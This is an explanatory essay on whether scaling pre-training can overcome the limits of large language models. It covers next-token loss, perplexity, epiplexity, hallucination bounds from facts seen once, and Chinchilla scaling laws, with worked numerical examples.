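# The limits of pre-training for large models, and whether scale alone can overcome them

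## What pre-training is, and what "scaling alone" could mean

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network processes a vast body of text and learns to predict what comes next at every point. *RLP* (2025), a paper on new training objectives, traces this idea from Claude Shannon's 1951 work through the 2003 neural language model of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to the GPT series.

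Most of what a finished model knows comes from pre-training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If that is right, a limit on pre-training would also limit much of what those techniques can achieve. Researchers disagree about whether such a limit exists and whether bigger networks, more text and more computing power would be enough to overcome it.

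### One training step

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, this example treats each word of "The cat sat on the mat" as one token. The network receives "The cat sat on the" and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Waterloo NLP's lecture slides, which use this example, give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01.

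Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. The loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. For "mat" that is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the next token had been "bench", the loss would have been 1.20, and for "dog" it would have been 4.61. This loss is called cross-entropy, and it measures the difference between the predicted distribution and the correct one. All but one of the terms in the general formula vanish, because the correct distribution is 1 for the actual next word and 0 for all others (Vassar College slides, 2025).

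The same calculation takes place at every position. With made-up probabilities for the earlier words, the whole sentence looks like this:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The cat | sat | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| The cat sat | on | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The cat sat on | the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.34. An algorithm called backpropagation now works out how that average would change if each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) rose slightly. An optimiser then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The true token's score gets an upward push equal to one minus the probability it received, and every other token's score gets a downward push equal to its own probability. So "mat", at 0.5, gets an upward push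 of 0.5, while "cat", at 0.05, gets one of 0.95, which is why surprising tokens change the network most. If the step raises the probability of "cat" from 0.05 to 0.06 and changes nothing else, the loss there falls to 2.81 and the average to 1.30. The process then repeats with the next batch of text, and a large training run continues for trillions of tokens.

The procedure fits in a small file. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* implements it in plain Python, with the comment "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The model has 4,192 parameters, while commercial models have billions. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), its loss falls from about 3.3, the level of random guessing, to about 2.37 in 1,000 steps.

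### Loss and perplexity

Written out, the pre-training loss of a model with weights θ on a text of T predicted tokens is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ; θ), summed over t = 1 to T,

where xₜ is the token at position t. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the same formula and calls it the fundamental training objective of modern language models. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Since L is an average of logarithms, this is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, taking the T-th root and inverting the result. For the cat sentence the product is 0.00125, its inverse is 800, and the fifth root of 800 is about 3.8. On average the network was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 3.8 equally likely tokens. Karpathy's little model went from a perplexity of about 27 to about 11.

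AI companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI's figures, relayed by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. These perplexities can't be compared with the earlier figure of 11, because the test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and the tokens were of a different kind. Losses are comparable only when the text and the way of splitting it into tokens are the same.

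The loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits needed to store each token, given the model, which is why Pachocki can use "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, measured compression on news articles that appeared after the release of Qwen3, a family of open models. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and one about 23 times larger needed 0.60, leaving out the considerable space that the models themselves take up. On either reading, the loss measures average prediction over whatever text the tester chose, not success at a task, so a token that decides whether a proof is valid counts for no more than a comma.

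### Objective, method, architecture and data

Complaints about "next-token prediction" often run together four design choices that developers can change separately.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises, here the loss above. Other objectives include masked language modelling, which hides words in a passage and has the network restore them from the context on both sides, and span corruption, which does the same with longer stretches of text. *RLP* attributes the dominance of next-token prediction to its fit with left-to-right writing and its strong results across tasks.

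The usual method is teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, not from its own predictions. In the table above, the network gave "cat" a low probability, but its next context was still "The cat". Because the whole text is available beforehand, the computer can score all positions in parallel. The code in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) does this by passing in the text twice, with the second copy shifted by one token. When people use the finished model, there is no true text to follow, so the model continues from its own output, one token at a time (autoregressive generation). Whether this mismatch does lasting damage is disputed. The same objective can also be trained with a different method. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) keeps the next token as the target, but has the model reason before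 each prediction and rewards it for correct predictions.

The architecture is the structure of the network, now usually a transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, every position computes how relevant each earlier position is to it and takes in a mixture of their contents, weighted by that relevance. In the second, a small network processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, which helps keep very deep stacks trainable. A mask hides all later tokens so that the network can't copy the answer. After the last layer, the vector at each position yields the scores for the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so easy and hard tokens get the same number of processing steps. This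 is a property of the transformer, and other architectures can learn from the same loss.

The formula does not determine which text goes into the training data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from selected examples, as no different from pre-training except that the dataset is much smaller and better. A model that plays chess badly after training on web pages may only need to train on records of more games.

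Suppose a model makes a mistake early in a long proof and never recovers. The cause could be the training objective, which rewards likely text whether or not it is correct. It could also be teacher forcing, because the model never had to continue from its own mistakes during training. The architecture may allow too little computation per token, or the data may lack failed attempts because mathematicians publish only their finished proofs. Each cause calls for a different fix, and only some fixes involve giving up next-token prediction.

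### What later training adds

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, a program or person scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's models learn at the RL stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Pre-training loss describes the base model, so it does not depend on post-training.

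Formally, pre-training minimises the loss at each token of a given text, whereas RL maximises the expected reward for a whole sequence that the model writes. The difference can be small, because an RL algorithm can keep the next-token loss and change where the text comes from. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes one such algorithm, STaR, which samples answers from the model, discards those with zero reward, fine-tunes on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, and repeats.

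Much recent RL trains models to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the model can use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. It can also refer back to its earlier steps.

### Four kinds of limit

"Pre-training cannot do this" may mean several things, and they differ in what would have to happen for the failure to go away.

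- A limit in principle remains at any finite scale of the recipe in question. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, no amount of training will get the loss on each toss below 0.69 on average.
- A limit of rate shrinks with scale, but too slowly to be affordable. If an error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, halving it takes about a million times as much compute.
- A limit of supply would disappear with more data, if the data existed. A language with a few hundred written pages is an example.
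- A limit of use is an ability that the base model has but does not show without further training or prompting, like the model that knows the answer and continues the exam paper.

The coin is a clear case because no predictor could predict it. Real cases are harder to classify because all four kinds of limit look the same from outside, with the model getting the answer wrong. Trying a remedy is more informative. If a better prompt brings out the right answer, the limit was in how the model was used. Raschka's view that pre-training equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it implies that many apparent failures of pre-training are limits of this kind. If a larger model trained in the same way also fails, that is weaker evidence of a limit in principle than it seems, because very slow improvement would look much the same over any range of scale a laboratory can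 afford. Telling the two apart usually takes a mathematical argument or a trend measured over several orders of magnitude.

### Three readings of "scaling alone"

Any limit in principle applies to a particular training recipe, so whether scale can overcome it depends on which parts of that recipe stay fixed.

On the narrow reading, "scaling alone" means using more parameters, data and compute while keeping the next-token objective, architecture and training stages unchanged. This is the most natural reading, and the one that fits scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from size, data and compute. But it describes hardly any real models, since developers change the data mix and much else with each generation. GPT-4.5 comes fairly close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, treats it as the one case between 2023 and late 2025 in which OpenAI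 made progress through a larger base model, and attributes nearly all the rest of its progress to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

A wider reading of "scaling alone", scaling with reinforcement learning (RL), also counts compute spent on RL and on longer reasoning. The essay *will scaling work*, written eight months after GPT-4's release, already took this view. Its case for optimism rested partly on synthetic data, self-play, and the observation that RL becomes far more practical once a base model gets some answers right.

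The broadest meaning of "scaling alone" includes any engineering needed to make scaling work, such as new optimisers, changed architectures and better data. This is partly reasonable, because simply enlarging a network often makes training unstable, and somebody has to fix that before more compute can help. But the definition is close to unfalsifiable, since whatever succeeds next will have used a lot of compute and so will count as scaling. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, much less than outsiders had assumed, because better algorithms had outpaced the growth in compute. Calling that a success of scale stretches the term too far.

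Faisal's report also has figures that two people could argue about even if they agreed on all the facts. The figures combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes a model's general ability in one number.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
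| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first person says that scaling alone was losing effectiveness, since GPT-4.5, the larger pre-training effort, gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 with practically no change in loss. The second person says that scaling was working very well, and points to the same 22 points, which came from large-scale RL and longer reasoning. Both would agree that a lower pre-training loss did not produce o3 and that using more compute for RL helped to produce it. They would disagree only on a further question, such as whether a base model several times larger than GPT-4.5 would have matched o3 without RL.

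## What a perfect next-token predictor would and would not know

Whether a much larger base model could have matched o3 depends partly on how much there is to learn from predicting text. One answer is "nearly everything". The argument, usually associated with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes roughly like this:

1. Predicting a text well requires a model of whatever produced it.
2. People, proofs, experiments and events in the world produced the text that language models train on.
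3. So a good enough predictor must contain models of people, proofs, experiments and the world.
4. Bigger networks and more text will yield such a predictor at a price somebody can pay.
5. The right prompt will then bring out what it has learned.

Most versions stop at the third step, but scaling alone is enough only if the last two hold as well.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that is about to name the killer. On this view, a model that gives the right name a high probability must have solved the crime from the clues. But a model could also improve its prediction without solving the crime, by learning from other detective novels that the obvious suspect is usually innocent.

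### Better predictions make shorter files

Information theory makes the link between prediction and finding structure precise. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat", the made-up probabilities were 0.05 for "cat", 0.2 for "sat", and 0.5 each for "on", "the" and "mat". A method called arithmetic coding uses these predictions to turn the sentence into a compressed file.

The code divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each word in the vocabulary, each as wide as the word's probability. "Cat" gets a stretch 0.05 wide. The code divides that stretch in the same way for the next word, and "sat" gets a fifth of it, which is 0.01. The stretches for "on", "the" and "mat" are 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125 wide. Any number inside the last stretch identifies the whole sentence, because a receiver with the same network can rebuild the stretches and see which ones the number falls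 in. In theory, specifying a stretch of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, which is 9.6 here, and the actual code needs at most 11. Ordinary text files use 8 bits for each character, or 152 bits for those five words and their spaces. If the network had given "cat" a probability of 0.1, the theoretical length would be exactly one bit shorter.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as compressors on data very unlike the text they learn from. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs bigger, so the architecture alone doesn't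 explain Chinchilla's results. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed and it had to pick up the patterns within each chunk of 2,048 bytes, so the result is better evidence of a general ability to find patterns than of knowledge of photographs.

These figures leave out the weights. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but that rose to 1,409% when Delétang and colleagues counted the weights as part of the file. The weights matter because a program that stores a text can "predict" it perfectly without finding any structure in it, and only the program's size reveals this. The pre-training loss doesn't count the size of the weights. A low loss on new text does rule out pure copying, but it doesn't show how the network achieved that loss.

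### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what somebody wrote can be much harder than writing it. He is responding to a common objection to Sutskever's argument, that a model trained on human writing can at best write like a human. Suppose a web page lists numbers many hundreds of digits long, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page picked two primes for each number and multiplied them, which takes a computer almost no time. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the number, and no published method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

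Predicting a text can require more knowledge than writing it. Researchers write the results section of a scientific paper by recording what they measured, while a predictor has to anticipate the measurement. The same is true of human error. Someone who can predict which mistake you will make in a calculation understands both the calculation and you, and could imitate you, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are.

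This means that imitation doesn't limit a model to human level, because the loss can keep falling long after the model has passed it. Commenters on the post largely accepted this, but some objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because it compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. By that standard, computing the digits of pi is also harder than being a human. Rewarding a network for factoring also doesn't give it the means to factor, and Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will obviously fail on large primes.

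### What a learner with limited computation can extract

A predictor with unlimited computation could factor every number on that page. One that can divide but not factor would incur a loss of about 1,000 bits on the first of two 300-digit primes, then find the second by division. The best achievable loss therefore depends on the predictor's computing power as well as on the text, and "perfect" means little unless the amount of computation is specified.

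Finzi and colleagues build a theory of information on this. Fix a time limit T. Consider all programs that run within T and assign probabilities to the data X, and pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with this much time can find. The entropy covers whatever still looks random to it. For a neural network, the team's rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss never falls, the network has learned nothing, and if it falls at once and stays flat, there was little to learn. A long, slow decline means a lot of structure.

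One experiment trained a network on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 it soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall at all, and under rule 54 it kept falling as the network learned more. Each rule can be written in a few bits, so the simplicity of the process behind the data is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can learn from it.

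A learner may need abilities that the process generating its data never used. In another experiment, the team ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the network. The network had to work out these cells, which the data-generating program already had. The network's behaviour was consistent with trying all the possible values and eliminating those that the output contradicted. Its loss fell to the theoretical minimum, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. An easier version used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determined the odds of the next. The network was given some of the odds and learned both to use them and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the data-generating program only used odds it was given.

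A model with higher loss can have learned more than one with lower loss, as an experiment with chess shows. The team trained one set of models on game records followed by the final position, and a second set on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the second set ended with higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the second set matched the first on chess puzzles and clearly beat it at judging which side had the better position.

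These experiments make a good case that prediction can force a network to learn more than the data's creator put in. They are small, though, and the team designed several of them to produce this effect. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance, so a network could learn a lot that doesn't help with the intended task.

### What the text leaves out

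Text comes from people and the world, but it preserves only part of what happened. A blood-pressure trial may report an average drop of seven points when its description was equally compatible with four or ten. A perfect predictor that has read the description should spread its probability over all of these results, because it has no way to find out which is right. Similarly, if two explanations fit all existing text, even perfect inference can't determine which is correct, whereas a researcher can run an experiment to distinguish them.

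Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into a number. If X is the input and Y the target output, the reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes. Suppose a result could be any of 16 equally likely values, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the input narrows it down to 4 values, which is 2 bits. The ceiling is then 0.5 for every model of every size. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that extra context would remove, such as a missing document, and a part that nothing would remove because the answer is a matter of taste. As supporting evidence, the paper observes that the best models' scores on most writing benchmarks have bunched together well below the maximum, while maths benchmarks with bunched scores are nearly solved. That fits the theory, but scores would also bunch if the leading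 models simply shared the same weaknesses.

### Whether next-word prediction is "AI-complete"

A problem is AI-complete if solving it would amount to solving every other problem in AI. Human-level question answering is a popular candidate. A question and its answer form a text, so a model that could predict text well enough could answer questions. If question answering is AI-complete, then next-word prediction is too.

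In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a collection of sceptical arguments that the author doesn't fully endorse, Skalse notes that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were all better than people at guessing the next word, yet none of them could answer questions like a person. Human-level prediction is therefore not enough, so defenders of scaling have to say that the required performance is somewhere above human level, and it is then not obvious that scaling will reach it. One commenter replied that the usual score may hide what people are good at, because it counts every word equally and people may do better on the words that carry the meaning. Skalse agreed that people were better at producing representative text. On this account, good prediction can still require understanding, but average loss is a poor measure of how close a model has come to it.

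Skalse's other objection concerns the resources that good prediction requires. A system could store its entire training text in a table and look up what usually came next. Given enough text and memory, its predictions would eventually become as good as any predictions can be. Nobody thinks this is a route to general intelligence, since the table would have to be absurdly large. Many hopeless methods work in the limit, so the case for language models has to rest on how fast they improve, which has to be measured because it doesn't follow from the definition of the task.

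### Likely text and true text

Suppose a perfect predictor had trained only on text from before 1993, when Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and was then given the prompt "Here is a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem." Many people had written something like that over the centuries, and all of them had been wrong. The most likely continuation would therefore be a proof with a mistake in it, and the predictor would favor one even if it had learned enough mathematics to find a correct proof.

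Cleverer prompts don't obviously help. Before 1993, a page headed "From a mathematics textbook of 2050" was probably science fiction, so a perfect predictor would probably continue it as fiction. If the network were fine-tuned on questions and answers, its likely answer would be that the theorem remains unproved. Optimists reply that one could ask for the work of a mathematician more gifted than any who contributed to the corpus, and that a good enough model of people would extrapolate. Perhaps it would, but the corpus contains no writing by such a person, so nothing in pre-training checks whether the extrapolation is any good.

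Matching the distribution of text, knowing what is true, and acting on that knowledge are different things. Suppose 30% of the replies to some medical question on web forums are wrong. A network that matches the distribution gives a wrong reply 30% of the time, and any other rate would raise its loss on those forums. It may still contain the information that those replies are wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites several studies that detected models' fabrications by examining their internal workings or token probabilities, or by asking follow-up questions. The network can act on that information only if a prompt or later training makes true replies the likely ones. The perfect predictor in the Fermat example might also contain information it doesn't use, and its next-token loss would not reveal this.

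### Facts that appear only once

For some facts, the network has no hidden knowledge to bring out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper and an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala show that we should expect a base model to make such errors, at a rate we can estimate by counting facts in the training data.

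A corpus might contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, all correct. Of these, 800 million might be about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and the other 200 million about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of statements whose fact appears only once, which the 2025 paper calls the singleton rate, would then be 20%.

If we remove one statement at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere else in the corpus is exactly 20%. Drawing a new statement from the same source is nearly equivalent to this, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

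A model that writes birthday statements as the source does will therefore write about such people about 20% of the time. The corpus contains no information about their birthdays, so the model has to guess among 365 dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365. False statements make up 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.95%, of its output. It could avoid them by stating only birthdays found in the corpus, but it would then put all its probability on statements that make up 80% of what the source produces. It would no longer be calibrated, because its probabilities would not match real frequencies.

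The 2025 paper reaches the same figure by treating the model as a judge. Accept a date for a person if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and otherwise reject it. Then test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. The paper proves that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudged share) − (most valid answers to any question) / (fewest wrong ones) − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap: the difference between the probability that the model puts on the statements it accepts and the probability that the source puts on them. The reasoning takes two steps:

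- Every false date that the judge accepts has more than 1/364 of the model's probability for that person, so the judge can't accept many of them unless the model also writes them often.
- Every true date that it rejects has too little probability. In a calibrated model, the probability missing there must sit on other rejected statements, and nearly all of those are false.

The judge can be right every time about people in the corpus. For everyone else, the best it can do is reject every date, so it misjudges 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that 10% gives 20% again.

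For a corpus of N statements with singleton rate s, the full theorem says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a billion statements and s at 20%, the bound is 18.9% minus δ. With a million statements, it drops to 7.7% minus δ because the allowance for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate in the billion-statement case would be at most about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

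All this depends on δ being small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model put too little probability on the statements it was confident about, multiplying those probabilities by a constant and rescaling the rest would lower the loss, and training would normally make such a simple adjustment. OpenAI's chart shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

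The theorem also assumes that the corpus contains no errors, that questions come up as often as they do in the corpus, and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Real conditions are worse on all three counts, which should mean more errors. The theorem further assumes that each fact is arbitrary, so that no other fact gives a clue to it. Where that assumption fails, a model could make fewer errors. Arithmetic follows rules, for example, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. They say the same of article titles, which usually appear in many places, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a network too small to store everything.

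The bound does not depend on the network's size or the order in which it predicts words. A larger network trained on the same corpus therefore has the same minimum error rate, as would a model that fitted whole documents at once. More text can help a model learn a particular birthday by mentioning it again. But new text also introduces new people, and Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the sample becomes. Where that holds, more text cannot, even in principle, eliminate a calibrated base model's overall error rate.

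It is less certain how well the formula predicts real error rates. Miao and Kearns (2025) found the expected relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and false output in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, but the size of each effect varied so much with the model and the data that they drew only qualitative conclusions.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study the case where unseen facts are not arbitrary. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model could discover practically nothing, because hardly any unseen statements are true and all are about equally likely to be. Yet by 2026 models had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In science, existing data make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If a tenth of the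 plausible statements a model proposes are true, it makes one discovery for every nine false claims, and if half are true, it makes one for every false claim.

To test this, the team fine-tuned two open models on chemical data, varying the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models then had to propose materials that had entered a database after their training data ended. Models trained with a higher share got more materials right, and a DNA-editing task showed the same pattern. False proposals also rose on unseen materials from the same period as the training data. The trend disappeared when the models trained on the same examples three or five times. The experiments only loosely test the theorem, because they used fine-tuning rather than pre-training and counted combinations of elements that appeared once rather than single facts. They suggest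 that false claims and discoveries can come from the same tendency to go beyond the data, and that a model trained never to guess would produce fewer of both.

### Abstaining, looking things up and changing the marks

The theorem applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never invents anything. It has a database of answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. A language model can also learn to abstain, but only by becoming a worse predictor. If it abstained whenever it had not seen a birthday, δ in the example would rise to about 0.2, and its loss would increase wherever the source gives a date. Fixing this kind of error therefore requires moving away from perfect prediction, which is a job for post-training.

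Another remedy is to let the model search a database or the web. In Majumdar's terms, this adds the missing context to the input and raises the ceiling. It works for a birthday that is written down somewhere, but if the search finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain.

Most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure, and a random birthday guess loses almost nine points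 on average.

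## What more compute buys, by the scaling laws and by the labs' own loss curves

Scaling alone is enough only if a good predictor arrives at a price somebody can pay, so a lot depends on how fast the loss falls as developers spend more. Researchers estimate this by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula to their losses. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Chinchilla:

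L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the measured losses.

- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network and the corpus become. It covers whatever nobody could predict, such as a writer's choice between two equally good words.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network. A small network has to ignore the rarer patterns even if it sees unlimited text.
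- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. Some patterns are too rare or too faint in a small corpus for any network to learn.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss. Each is a power law, so multiplying N by ten divides the size term by 10^α, whatever the starting point. Researchers estimate E by extrapolating from models whose loss is still above it, because they can't measure it directly. E may include loss from patterns that transformers miss but another architecture could find.

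### A hundred times the compute

Hoffmann's team estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the team's data from a published chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted it badly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

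The error affected the estimate of how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with the same compute, a network twice as large can train on only half as much text. Enlarging the network by 1% lowers the size term by about α%, and the matching cut in text raises the data term by about β%. The split is therefore best when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected constants make both products about 0.028, so DeepMind's split was very close to the best one. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla was too large for its text, although DeepMind had built it to demonstrate the right balance.

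With the corrected constants, multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten, and then by ten again, gives these losses:

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

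The first hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. With the original constants, it would fall by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. The second hundredfold increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first, and it requires 140 trillion tokens of text, which may not exist. Enlarging only the network doesn't remove the need for more text. Even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly higher than that of the model in the second row.

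By the formula, a large enough finite network and corpus could reach any loss above E, but each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by about 50, so three halvings take more than 100,000 times as much. Only E is a limit in principle, and it applies only to this training recipe and this kind of text.

A fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.886 is less than 5%, but it can come from a large improvement on a few tokens. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most are either easy or too hard to predict for both models. Suppose the whole improvement came from one token in fifty. The loss on those tokens would then have fallen by 50 × 0.088, or 4.4, and a token to which the smaller model gave a probability of 1% would get 81% from the larger one. The larger model would be far more useful if those tokens decided whether a program runs, whereas hardly anyone would notice the same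 average improvement spread evenly over all tokens.

### Why the loss follows a power law

Several theories try to explain the shape of the curve, and they disagree about whether it comes from the text or from the network.

One group derives it from the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the question of how far back a model can usefully look. A word at the beginning of a story changes the odds of a word a hundred tokens later, but only slightly, and in a small corpus that effect is indistinguishable from chance. In a larger corpus it stands out, and a model can learn to use it. The derivation goes like this:

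1. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart weakens with distance, roughly in proportion to n^−κ.
2. In a corpus of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^−½. A real correlation is usable only if it is larger than this, which is true up to a distance of about D^(1/2κ).
3. The more context a model can use, the less uncertain the next token is. The part of this uncertainty that more context would remove shrinks in proportion to n^−γ.
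4. Putting the usable distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/2κ).

With made-up values of κ = 1 and γ = 0.3, training on a hundred times as much text lets the model use context from ten times as far back, which halves its reducible loss.

The formula needs no adjusting to fit the losses, because κ and γ describe the text. The team estimated them for two collections, one of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of Wikipedia articles, and then trained small transformers on each from scratch. The losses fell at about the predicted rate, and the match was closest for models with long contexts. The test is slightly less than independent, because the team had to infer γ from the losses of trained models. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so γ can't be estimated by counting. On the stories, though, three different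 types of transformer gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

The theory covers only the data term, and the team tested it only on small models. It also assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect to be true of shallow networks. If the theory also holds for frontier models, replacing one deep architecture with another might lower the loss but wouldn't make it fall faster as the corpus grows, though changing the text could. The paper cites Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who beat the usual power law, in theory and in practice, by selecting training examples.

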